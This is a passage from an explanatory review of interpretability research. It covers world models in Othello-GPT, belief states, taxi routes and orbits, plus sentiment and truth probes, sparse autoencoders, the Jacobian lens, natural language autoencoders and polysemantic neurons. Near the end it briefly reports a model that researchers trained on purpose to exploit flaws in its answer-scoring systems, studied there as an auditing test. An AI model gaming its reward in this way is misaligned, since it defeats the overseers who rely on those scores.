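*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026), however, concludes that in board-game models the causal link between the board read by a probe and the predicted move is weak. In the models' final representation, the direction that would most change the predicted move was almost at right angles to the one that would most change the probe's reading. Tests with sequences designed to provoke illegal moves also suggested that the probe was closer to the true board than the model's prediction was. But the probe and the prediction both used the final representation, and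 a network could already have used the board to work out its moves in earlier layers. The successful edits to Othello-GPT changed several layers.

### Local rules

A network can represent the board without a compact program for updating it. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin and colleagues, 2024) argues that Othello-GPT computes the board with many separate rules, each covering a small area. One rule is roughly "if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, shift B4, C4 and D4 towards 'theirs'". This is sometimes wrong, for example when one of those discs is really "mine", and later layers have to correct the result.

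The step from board to legal moves looks similar. Individual neurons in layers 4 to 6 detected 75.2% of the 1,036 patterns of discs in a line that can make a move legal, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) above 0.99. Turning off such neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the corresponding move by 1.5% on average and barely changed the probabilities of other moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) automated the search for such neurons with decision trees, which represent a neuron's behaviour as a series of yes-or-no questions about the board. The trees did about as well with the probes' readings of the board as with the true board.

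Many of these rules serve to compute the board, though critics of the idea that networks learn world models often cite them. Commenters on the original post also questioned whether a transformer could do much better. An ordinary program would replay the game one move at a time, with up to 60 updates in sequence. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, and it cannot feed the board it computes for one move back into its early layers to compute the next. Applying many partial rules in parallel may therefore be close to the best available solution.

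There is clearer evidence of a shortcut late in the game. From about move 30, Nanda and colleagues sometimes found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common as the game went on. Near the end, more of the empty squares are legal moves, so a network can predict many legal moves by tracking which squares are empty. But editing the network's internal board still changed its predictions at this stage, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit, so the network apparently uses both methods.

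### Beliefs about a hidden state

The moves of an Othello game determine the board. In many other processes, even a perfect observer would remain uncertain about the state. The standard example is a hidden Markov model, which moves randomly between unobserved states and emits tokens with probabilities that depend on the state.

Suppose the state is A or B with probability 0.5 each, and the process emits the token "x" 90% of the time in A and 20% of the time in B. If the first token is "x", Bayes' rule gives

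P(A | x) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 = 0.82.

This updated probability, called a belief, is the posterior from the previous section. If the state doesn't change, the probability that the next token is also "x" is 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.2, or 0.77. The probability of "x" was 0.55 before the first token, and a predictor that stayed at 0.55 would have a higher loss. If the state has a 10% chance of switching after each token, the belief in A falls to about 0.75 before the next one. Recent tokens then count for more than old ones, so a simple tally of past tokens isn't enough to compute the belief.

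For several states, the belief is a list of probabilities η. After token x, the update is

η′ = η T(x) / (η T(x) **1**),

where each entry of the matrix T(x) is the probability of emitting x and moving from one state to another, and multiplying by the column of ones **1** adds up the results. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gives the link to prediction: the best next-token probabilities are the belief multiplied by a fixed matrix. Two histories that lead to the same belief have the same future, so a predictor can ignore every other difference between them. If two beliefs imply different futures, merging them will eventually make some prediction worse.

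Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, using a process with three hidden states and three tokens. A belief about the three states is a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. Repeatedly updating the belief produces a fractal pattern of points, which the researchers could calculate in advance. They trained a small transformer on the tokens alone, then fitted a linear map from its final 64-number representations to the correct beliefs.

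The map reproduced the fractal, even when they fitted it on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, all the points collapsed to the middle of the triangle, so the fit had not forced the pattern onto arbitrary data. This result is much stronger evidence for the latent-variable account than a table of word pairs, since it covers intermediate probabilities. But the map recovered the probabilities, whereas the theorem of Liu and Gong's group predicts their logarithms. The two are nearly linear functions of each other for moderate beliefs, but not near certainty.

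The experiment didn't show that the transformer calculates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and it used far fewer states than any language has. For realistic data, a belief about the complete state would need more numbers than a representation contains.

*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) suggests one answer to the earlier objection that the theory yields combinations of concepts instead of individual ones. It studied transformers trained on data from several hidden factors that are independent of each other once the tokens are known. Five factors with three states each have 243 combinations, so a joint belief about all of them takes 242 numbers. Separate beliefs take only two numbers per factor, or ten. Without any labels, the transformers learned the separate form, representing each factor in its own set of directions at right angles to the others, even when they had room for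 the joint form. When the data did not divide cleanly into factors, they still began with an approximate division and added dimensions later.

A linear map can recover beliefs about factors even when they influence each other. In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), it did so for two hidden processes. R², the share of variation that a fit explains, was at least 0.992 for each.

### Distinctions that the next token does not need

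Two beliefs can give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones. Shai and colleagues studied a process that emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they are the same. A predictor needs the first bit to predict the third, even though the first bit doesn't help predict the second.

This process has 36 distinct beliefs, many with identical next-token predictions. Distances between the transformer's representations closely matched distances between the beliefs (R² = 0.95), but matched distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). Recovering the beliefs required combining representations from all the layers, because the final layer had lost some of the distinctions that no longer mattered for predicting the next token.

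A transformer doesn't strictly need to store such information to predict the next token, because it can look back at earlier tokens. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and can't look back, so its running state has to preserve whatever will matter later. In 2024 Rick Goldstein built a transformer by hand that solves the three-bit task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so the linear form isn't required either.

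*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) attributes the extra information partly to pre-caching, in which the network computes something at one position that helps at a later one. It also points to weight sharing: all positions use the same weights, so a calculation that is useful at some positions also runs at others. The paper finds that these two effects maintain Othello-GPT's board representation, whereas the direct training signal for the next move favours grouping together boards that allow the same moves.

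In a simpler world, what networks learn depends on their architecture. In *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026), a walker takes 20 random steps on a grid but must finish at a set endpoint. Its position and the number of steps left determine the probabilities of all its future moves. For instance, a walker that is far from the endpoint and has few steps left must head towards it. In one version, obstacles gave three positions the same probabilities for the next step but different probabilities for later steps. Transformers still represented the three positions differently.

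The transformers computed position in a single attention step. Attention averaged the vectors for all the moves so far with roughly equal weights, and opposite moves had vectors in opposite directions. After "right, right, up", the average displacement is (0.67, 0.33), and multiplying by the three moves gives the position (2, 1). Just after the attention step, the average displacement and the logarithm of time together explained 86% to 99% of the variation in the representations. Later layers converted these coordinates into next-step probabilities.

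Sixty recurrent networks predicted the walks equally well. Probes could recover position from them too, but it was mixed with other information rather than held in separate coordinates. The task explains why both transformers and recurrent networks contained the position, but the separate coordinates depended on how transformers compute.

### Taxi routes

A high rate of legal moves can be very weak evidence that a network tracks the state of a game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a variant of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that picks columns at random makes a legal move in over 99% of states without any information about the board.

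Their main experiment used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments. Each training sequence gave a taxi's starting point and destination, followed by directions such as north or south-east. The researchers trained transformers on three kinds of route: shortest paths, shortest paths with randomly altered street lengths, and random walks. Nearly every turn the models predicted was legal, and a linear probe could usually find the taxi's current intersection.

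The researchers then tested continuations longer than one turn. In the first test, two routes led to the same intersection with the same destination, so a model should allow the same continuations after both. In the second, the intersections or destinations differed, and if a continuation was possible after only one of the routes, a model should allow it only after that route. A perfect map would score 1 on both tests.

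| Training routes | Intersection read correctly | Same state treated alike | Different states distinguished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Altered shortest paths | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The researchers also tried to draw each model's map from the routes it generated. Even the random-walk model's map contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. Random mistakes don't fully explain this, because adding errors to true routes at the model's error rate gave a much better map.

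The shortcomings mattered when the taxi had to leave its route. With random detours at 1% of turns, the shortest-path model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. With detours at 50% of turns, it fell to zero, while the random-walk model still completed 97% of routes. Shortest paths use the streets in limited ways, so a model can do well on them by learning common sequences of turns. Random walks reach the same intersection by many routes and leave it in many ways, so predicting them depends less on common sequences and more on the map.

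The same contrast appeared in Othello, where the model trained on random games did well on both tests, while one trained on championship games did poorly and soon failed when the researchers forced unusual moves. The source data had only about 140,000 championship games, against 20 million random ones, so the difference could be due to quantity as well as variety. The taxi experiment is some evidence that quantity isn't the only factor, because the altered shortest paths supplied 14 times as many tokens as the plain ones, yet the scores were about the same.

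*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) changed the interpretation of the random-walk model. A bad map drawn from a model's output could mean that its internal map is wrong, or that it makes mistakes in locating the taxi and choosing a route on a good map. The researchers examined the network itself and found a highly faithful map of Manhattan, and targeted edits showed that the network used it to navigate. The strange streets were therefore poor evidence about this model's internal map, though its navigation errors were real. The analysis does not show that the models trained on shortest paths, which did much worse on the original tests, also have good maps.

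Changing the training objective may help too. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), transformers trained to predict their own next internal representation as well as the next token produced a map closer to the real one.

### Orbits

The motion of planets can be predicted without the law of gravity. Johannes Kepler described their orbits as ellipses decades before Isaac Newton explained them by a force. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer would learn the shape of the orbits or the force behind them, using 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin a token. The model's predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

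The model was then trained further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. If it already represented the quantities in Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough, but its predictions were poor even for our own solar system. In a larger test, a program searched for formulas that matched the model's predicted forces and found a different wrong one for each of five samples. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), where m₁ is a mass, and did not depend on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law.

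The larger test was arguably unfair in one respect. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but a light planet's mass barely affects its orbit, so the model could infer almost nothing about the mass from positions alone. This doesn't explain the failure in our solar system, where each planet has a fixed mass that the model could have learned from the examples.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the problem to the tokens. Tokens for neighbouring bins start training with unrelated vectors, so the network has to learn from data that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. In the original model, the best linear map from token vectors to coordinates had an R² of only 0.86, too rough for accurate distances. Using fewer bins improved the fit greatly. The researchers also trained transformers on continuous coordinates instead of tokens, which is not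 strictly next-token prediction. They trained these models to minimise the squared error and added noise to past positions so that small mistakes would not build up.

Even with these changes, what the networks learned depended on how many past positions they received. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998), but the forces less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the probes recovered the forces better (R² about 0.999) than the ellipse's dimensions and orientation.

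A standard approximation from mechanics shows why two positions favour forces:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. The last term bends its path through the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. An ellipse is hard to fit to two noisy points, so a network that sees only two positions does better to calculate the force. A network that sees 100 positions can fit the ellipse and follow it. Ellipses are as much a human concept as forces, so the long-context network did learn something human-interpretable, though a probe for forces alone would have made it look like a partial failure. It also predicted future positions more accurately than the two-position network, so training for accuracy alone would favour Kepler's ellipses over Newton's forces.

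## What has been read out of models trained on ordinary text?

To find out what a network trained on ordinary text represents, researchers either look for something people have already labeled, such as the verdict of a review or the coordinates of a city, or find a signal in the network first and then describe it. They can't compare the network with a known board or street map, because ordinary text doesn't come with one.

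### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, 2017) trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon product reviews, about 38 billion bytes. Its only task was to predict the next byte, which is roughly one character, so it was a base model. It was not obvious that such a low-level task would teach a network anything as abstract as an opinion.

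The network had a single layer of 4,096 units. The researchers ran labelled reviews through it and trained a linear probe on the units' final values, with a penalty that drives most of the probe's weights to zero. One unit stood out among those the probe relied on. Its values for IMDB film reviews fell into two clusters, one for positive reviews and one for negative ones. A single cut-off on this unit's value classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a probe on all 4,096 units.

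On single sentences from film reviews, the probe needed only about a dozen labelled examples to match some earlier systems trained on the full dataset. A probe can't learn much from so few examples, so the network must already have separated praise from complaint.

The unit also affected the text the network generated. When the researchers held it at +1, the network produced reviews such as "Best hammock ever!" At −1, it produced complaints about blank packages and broken products, though these sometimes included a cheerful sentence.

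The sentiment neuron therefore supports three of the four claims: the information was present, it was about as readable as it could be, and the network used it. The evidence for the fourth, that prediction was the cause, is weaker. One of the main rival methods, a sentence encoder trained to predict neighbouring sentences, had learned from books, so its poorer results could be due to its training text rather than its task. Radford and colleagues suspected this and chose training text that resembled their tests. The advantage shrank on other kinds of text. On Yelp reviews of businesses, a 10,000-fold increase in labelled examples raised accuracy by little more than one percentage point, and the final 95.22% was slightly below the 95.64% of a linear classifier that used only words and short phrases.

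### Places, dates and truth

Later studies probed general-purpose models. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used the base versions of Llama 2, a family of models from Meta with 7 to 70 billion weights. They ran the names of places and of things with a date through each model and recorded the representation at the last token of each name, layer by layer. They then fitted a linear probe by minimising

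‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖².

Each row of A is the representation of one name, the matching row of Y holds its true latitude and longitude or its date, and W holds the probe's weights. The first term is the squared error and the second penalises large weights. Without the penalty, a probe on vectors of 4,096 numbers could fit the coordinates of 4,000 places perfectly, even if the vectors had nothing to do with geography. The researchers chose λ by repeatedly leaving out one name and predicting its coordinates or date with a probe fitted to the rest.

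The probes found linear representations of space and time, as we would expect from Karkada and colleagues' theory. But probes alone can't show that a model uses these representations.

Truth is a harder case because nothing in the training text marks a statement as true. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark examined base models of the LLaMA family using plain true and false statements. Their method, mass-mean probing, subtracts the average representation of the false statements from that of the true ones. If the averages are (2, 1) for true statements and (0, 1) for false ones, the truth direction is (2, 0), where the second number is 0 because both averages share the same value there. They report that this method identified truth directions better than other linear probes did. They conclude from plots, probes and interventions that sufficiently large language models represent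 the truth of such statements linearly.

The direction may instead track how likely a sentence is. "Paris is the capital of France" is true, but it is also common, and representing how common a sentence is would clearly help a network predict text. A truth direction is convincing only if it also separates true statements from false ones when the true ones are less likely. Even then, the evidence covers short factual sentences, a small part of what people mean by truth.

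### Features by the million

Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that was active for several unrelated kinds of input, including academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The neuron comes from a 2023 study in which Bricken and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on a one-layer base model. A human rater who did not know which were which scored the resulting features as much more interpretable than the neurons. However, *I Can See Everything* reports audits in which most neurons of a much larger model had one main function.

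In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on representations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial chat model that had been through post-training. Many features responded to the same concept in several languages, and to both concrete instances and abstract discussions of it. Some also responded to images, although the autoencoders had been trained only on text. A feature that responds to a word, its translation and a picture probably detects more than a string of letters. But Claude 3 Sonnet could process images, so its training went beyond predicting text, and that additional training may have produced the link between words and pictures.

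*Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts* (Lee, 2024) describes the best-known test of these features. Anthropic added the direction of the Golden Gate Bridge feature to the model's representation of every word and let the public talk to the result for 24 hours. The chatbot worked the bridge into its answer whatever the question. Anthropic also identified features for coding errors, immunology, racism and deception. The test shows that adding a feature can control behaviour, but because the feature was added so strongly, the test provides little evidence of what it does in an ordinary conversation.

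These two studies set the field's direction for a while. By 2024 and 2025, according to *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, researchers had become less optimistic, partly because different teams found different features in the same model and many features were vaguer than their labels. They gave up hope of finding a single technique that would explain everything, and some newer tools describe a model's activity in words from the start.

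### Words that a model is ready to produce

In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which labels a model's representations with tokens from the model's vocabulary. The model's output vectors already provide such labels at the last layer, and an older method, the logit lens, applies the same vectors to the middle layers. But a middle layer may store a concept along a different direction from the concept's output vector. For example, if a middle layer represents "spider" as h = (3, 0) and the output vector for "spider" is (0, 1), their inner product is 0, and the logit lens does not detect the concept.

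The new method, the Jacobian lens, first translates h into the coordinates of the last layer. The researchers measured how a small change in h alters the last layer's representation at the same position and at later ones, then averaged the effect over 1,000 texts. This gives one matrix J for each layer. Apart from a rescaling step, the score is then

score of token y = w(y)·(J h).

If J turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), then J h is (0, 3) and "spider" scores 3. The averaging is meant to pick out words that a representation makes more likely in general, rather than only in one context.

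Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a post-trained model. When one prompt read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" ranked high in the middle layers, though it appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the representation's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions, with the rest left unchanged, changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, swaps produced the matching answer in 70% of cases in Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers did, so the model apparently used the animal before it had computed the number. This makes it less likely that the swaps worked only because the "ant" direction contained some "6".

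The model could also use a single direction in several calculations. Replacing the direction for "France" with the one for "China" changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent to the Chinese ones. This goes further than the probes for latitude and longitude, because it shows a model using a representation of a place. However, such exchanges gave the expected answer in only 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, or 101 at double strength. Countries worked best and number words worst. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or the directions for those words may not match its own representation of them well.

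Much of ordinary text prediction does not depend on these directions. When the model had read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one, it said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Similarly, when the model predicted the next word of a story set in the past, it used the right tense, although "past" never appeared among the lens's top words. "Past" did appear when the model was asked when the events took place.

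The researchers also removed the ten most active word directions at every position, except those for words the model was about to produce. In the strongest version, accuracy on two-step questions like the one about the spider fell almost to zero, while most predictions on ordinary text changed much less. The predictions that did change tended to depend on something the text implied but did not state, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species' name. A network can therefore use tense or language to predict text without representing it in the form it uses to answer questions about it, so a search for a single representation of a concept may miss others.

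### What the base model already has

The same study applied the lens to both a post-trained model and its base version. In one example, a user says they took 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and that "all my pain is gone". At the word "is", the top words in the post-trained model included "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". When the dose was changed to a standard 1,000 mg, they included "safe". In the base model, the top words were "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses.

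The base model had some of these concepts too. In nine prompts where the user mentioned a recent death while asking about something practical, words such as "sorry" and "grief" ranked at the top in both models during the reply. In the post-trained model, they also ranked at or near the top while it was processing the user's message, more so than in the base model. Next-token prediction seems to have been enough to produce a representation of grief that is active during a sympathetic reply. Post-training changed when that representation became active and tied it to the assistant's reaction instead of the text itself.

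A third comparison asked both models to copy a sentence without thinking about a named thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The forbidden concept became active in both. In the post-trained model, words beginning with "fail" also reached the top five in 93% of trials and "damn" in 82%, against 17% and 30% in the base model. The researchers tentatively read this as the model registering its failure, but they did not show that the failure, rather than the instruction, caused the signal. Either way, the comparison supports the earlier caution about chat assistants, especially for signals that concern the assistant itself.

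### Translating activity into text

A ranked list of single words cannot express an idea such as "the user's first language is probably Russian". In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model to produce full descriptions instead. The first copy receives a representation h in place of a word and writes a text about it. The second receives only that text and produces a reconstruction of h, written ĥ. Training reduces ‖h − ĥ‖², as in a sparse autoencoder, but the information passes through a few paragraphs of English instead of a list of features.

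The researchers measured success by the fraction of variance the reconstructions explained (R²). Always guessing the mean scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. They first trained both copies of the model on summaries of texts written by Claude Opus 4.5, which gave a score of about 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 on Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, all post-trained models.

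Some descriptions led to findings that researchers could check. An early version of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led researchers to search the training data, where they found examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language.

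The descriptions can also guide interventions. Before Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, along with related words, such as "carrots" to "cheese". They then converted both versions back into representations and added the difference to the model's own representation. The model used the new rhyme about half the time.

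However, the loss doesn't reward readable text. In early runs without the summaries, some descriptions became garbled even as the score improved. The fluent English therefore comes largely from the starting point the researchers chose, and is not evidence that the representation itself consists of parts that people would recognise. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so they seem to work through their meaning rather than a hidden code.

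Many of the details are also false. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Statements about general themes were right more often than names or quotations, and statements that recurred at several positions were more reliable than isolated ones. The rate of false statements stayed roughly the same during training while the score rose, so a description that yields a better copy of h is not necessarily more accurate. Researchers can check claims about the text that a model has read, but they have no such check for claims about what it suspects or intends.

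Activation oracles, a related tool, answer a researcher's questions about a representation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some and found that rewording a question could shift the scores by 10%. The oracles also confidently made up answers, which were harder to spot because the question itself suggests a plausible answer.

### How much is left unexplained

How much of a model's activity can be read depends on the tool. In the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5, about 25 word directions were typically active at once, and they accounted for no more than 10% of the variance at any layer. The Jacobian lens found almost nothing that made sense in roughly the first third of the network. Even in the middle layers, the researchers could not explain some of the top-ranked words, and they have not measured how often this happens.

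Variance is a poor guide to importance, though. Averaged representations of single concepts had only 6% to 7% of their variance along the word directions. The researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, then exchanged it for another item. Exchanging only the part along the word directions brought the new item into the top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the other 93%, scaled to the same size. The remainder may also be understandable to people, because the sparse autoencoder features outside the word directions mostly concerned syntax and bookkeeping, and people have names for much of syntax.

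Whole text descriptions recover more, but a score of 0.6 to 0.8 leaves 20% to 40% of the variance at the chosen layer unexplained, and some descriptions also contain false statements. Sparse autoencoders can miss entire concepts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit supposed flaws in the systems that score its answers. An autoencoder trained on general text had a feature for one of the resulting habits, adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea behind all of the habits. The text descriptions sometimes named that idea explicitly.

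No one knows how much of the rest will ever become readable. Chris Olah, a co-author of both of Anthropic's sparse autoencoder studies, has said that a large fraction may be "effectively unobservable dark matter" (quoted in *The Beauty of Something Grown*). Anthropic has already used the text descriptions to audit models before release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest treating the descriptions as a source of hypotheses to check with other methods, and advise scepticism about individual factual claims in them.

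## Does a single neuron carry a single meaning?

Radford and colleagues found a sentiment neuron that separated praise from complaint almost by itself, but researchers came to regard such neurons as exceptions. Most neurons seemed to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. The standard example is a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* gives the usual interpretation that, as far as anyone could tell, cats and cars shared no underlying feature and the neuron just happened to respond to both.

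Nick Cammarata rejected this interpretation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026. Cammarata, who works at the AI startup Goodfire, co-wrote the 2020 paper that made the cat and car neuron famous. He now argues that the neuron makes sense, and that most neurons in language models have one main meaning.

### Five features in two neurons

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons has been superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the network needs features for "dog", "apple", "heart", "snow" and "tax". Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles to each other, but five fit if they are spaced 72 degrees apart.

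| Feature | Angle | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| apple | 72° | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| heart | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| snow | 216° | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| tax | 288° | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Neuron A has a positive value for dogs, apples and tax, and neuron B has a positive value for apples and hearts. Someone who inspected either neuron alone would find no common theme, because each meaning in this layer corresponds to one of the five directions.

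A later layer can measure a feature by taking the inner product of the two neurons' values and that feature's direction. If only "dog" is present, its reading is 1, but the absent features "apple" and "tax" also have readings of 0.31, the cosine of 72 degrees. This interference does little harm, since subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero leaves only "dog". But if "dog" and "heart" are present together, their readings are only 0.19 each, while the reading for "apple" is 0.62. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes the same kind of confusion.

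The arrangement is still worthwhile if the features rarely occur together. If each of the five is present in 1% of contexts, independently of the others, two or more occur together in only about 0.1% of contexts. The network can then represent five features with two neurons and make only occasional mistakes.

Superposition is one explanation of polysemantic neurons, but *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists three others, so finding many polysemantic neurons doesn't prove superposition. In the simplest of the three, the features don't overlap but also don't line up with the neurons, as in the earlier example of tense and sentiment rotated by 45 degrees.

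If a network packs unrelated features together wherever they fit, researchers can learn almost nothing from which features share a neuron, and they first need a tool such as a sparse autoencoder to separate the features. If the network groups features for a reason, researchers can study the neurons directly.

### The survey of GPT-2 XL

A measurement from 2023 suggested that studying single neurons is a poor way to find interpretable concepts. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Cammarata explains that this score meant the rater could not form any hypothesis about the neuron.

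The other was a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI. It used GPT-4 to describe each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a base model, and scored each description by how well it predicted the neuron's activity. By the project's most generous measure, only about 5,200 of the neurons (1.7%) were interpretable. A low score could mean either that a neuron had no single meaning or that GPT-4 had missed it.

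### The cat and car neuron again

Cammarata had looked hundreds of times at the images that activate the cat and car neuron before he spent a few seconds asking what they might have in common. His answer was a V shape, which appears in a cat's pointed face and in the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also responds to V-shaped flames, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that the neuron responds to foxes' faces but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These other cases are better evidence for the V shape than the cats and cars, because anyone who bases a description on a set of images will make it fit those images.

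Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the new version clarifies that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share. This is a weaker claim than calling the neuron a V-shape detector, but it contradicts the idea that grouping cats with cars was arbitrary.

The essay also withdraws the original example of superposition, in which InceptionV1 appeared to spread a car feature across a set of dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit with this structure.

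Cammarata also trained versions of InceptionV1 with a better architecture, across a 300-fold range of sizes. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were in the improved version with the same size and training data. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general, where larger versions had several for particular kinds of car. If superposition were the main response to a shortage of neurons, neurons in the small networks should have mixed unrelated things instead.

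*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) provides some evidence on the other side. It applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of the original network and separated some polysemantic neurons into cleaner features.

### Neurons that grow offshoots

For language models, Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts to detect things related to what it already detects, and then things related to those. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would probably think they were unrelated.

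Other neurons that seemed to mix unrelated meanings looked more consistent on closer inspection. The newsletter thezvi quotes Cammarata's account of a neuron that responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali text and to web addresses in Base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits. The decoded addresses and the translated Bengali both contained "pr" words. Another neuron responded to text about the Titanic and seemed to have unrelated functions as well. It was often detecting that the next word would be "boat", but the analysis tool missed this because it used only the preceding text.

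The Titanic neuron apparently groups some contexts by what follows them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined neurons by what they add to the running sum. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and also when the question is who wrote the fourth Gospel. An existing automated description of when the neuron is active does not mention "John". The neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs, but it has the same effect on the prediction in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases.

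It is less clear whether these neurons carry human concepts. "The next word is John" is easy to understand, but it combines people and things that a reader would keep apart. Other neurons have a specific function that isn't a concept. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work on neurons that regulate how confident the prediction is. Recursive generalization explains why "iy" and "do it yourself" share a neuron, but no ordinary word covers both.

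### From 1.7% to 90%

Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata now estimates, based on a random sample of 500, that about 70% of GPT-2 XL's neurons have one main meaning. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a much newer model, he and his colleagues estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" had one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so had two related jobs, and the researchers did not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

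GPT-2 XL did not change between 2023 and 2026, so the increase from 1.7% to 70% must come from the tools and the criterion. The 2023 project measured how well a written description predicted a neuron's activity, while the newer estimate is based on whether a neuron has one main meaning. A neuron for the Titanic that is also weakly active for other voyages and for steam engines could easily meet the newer criterion but not the older one. With 500 neurons, sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, which is too small to explain the increase.

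The figure for Qwen3-32B also counts something different. GPT-2's neurons are of the simple kind that pass one inner product through a non-linear function. Recent models mostly use gated neurons, which multiply two inner products, u and g, after passing one of them through a non-linear function σ:

activation = σ(g) × u

Because u can be positive or negative, a gated neuron has a positive pole, where it adds its output vector, and a negative pole, where it subtracts it. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) show in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that strong positive and strong negative activations correspond to two input directions nearly at right angles. A neuron could therefore respond to legal language at one pole and to recipes at the other, and the audit would count it as two poles with one job each.

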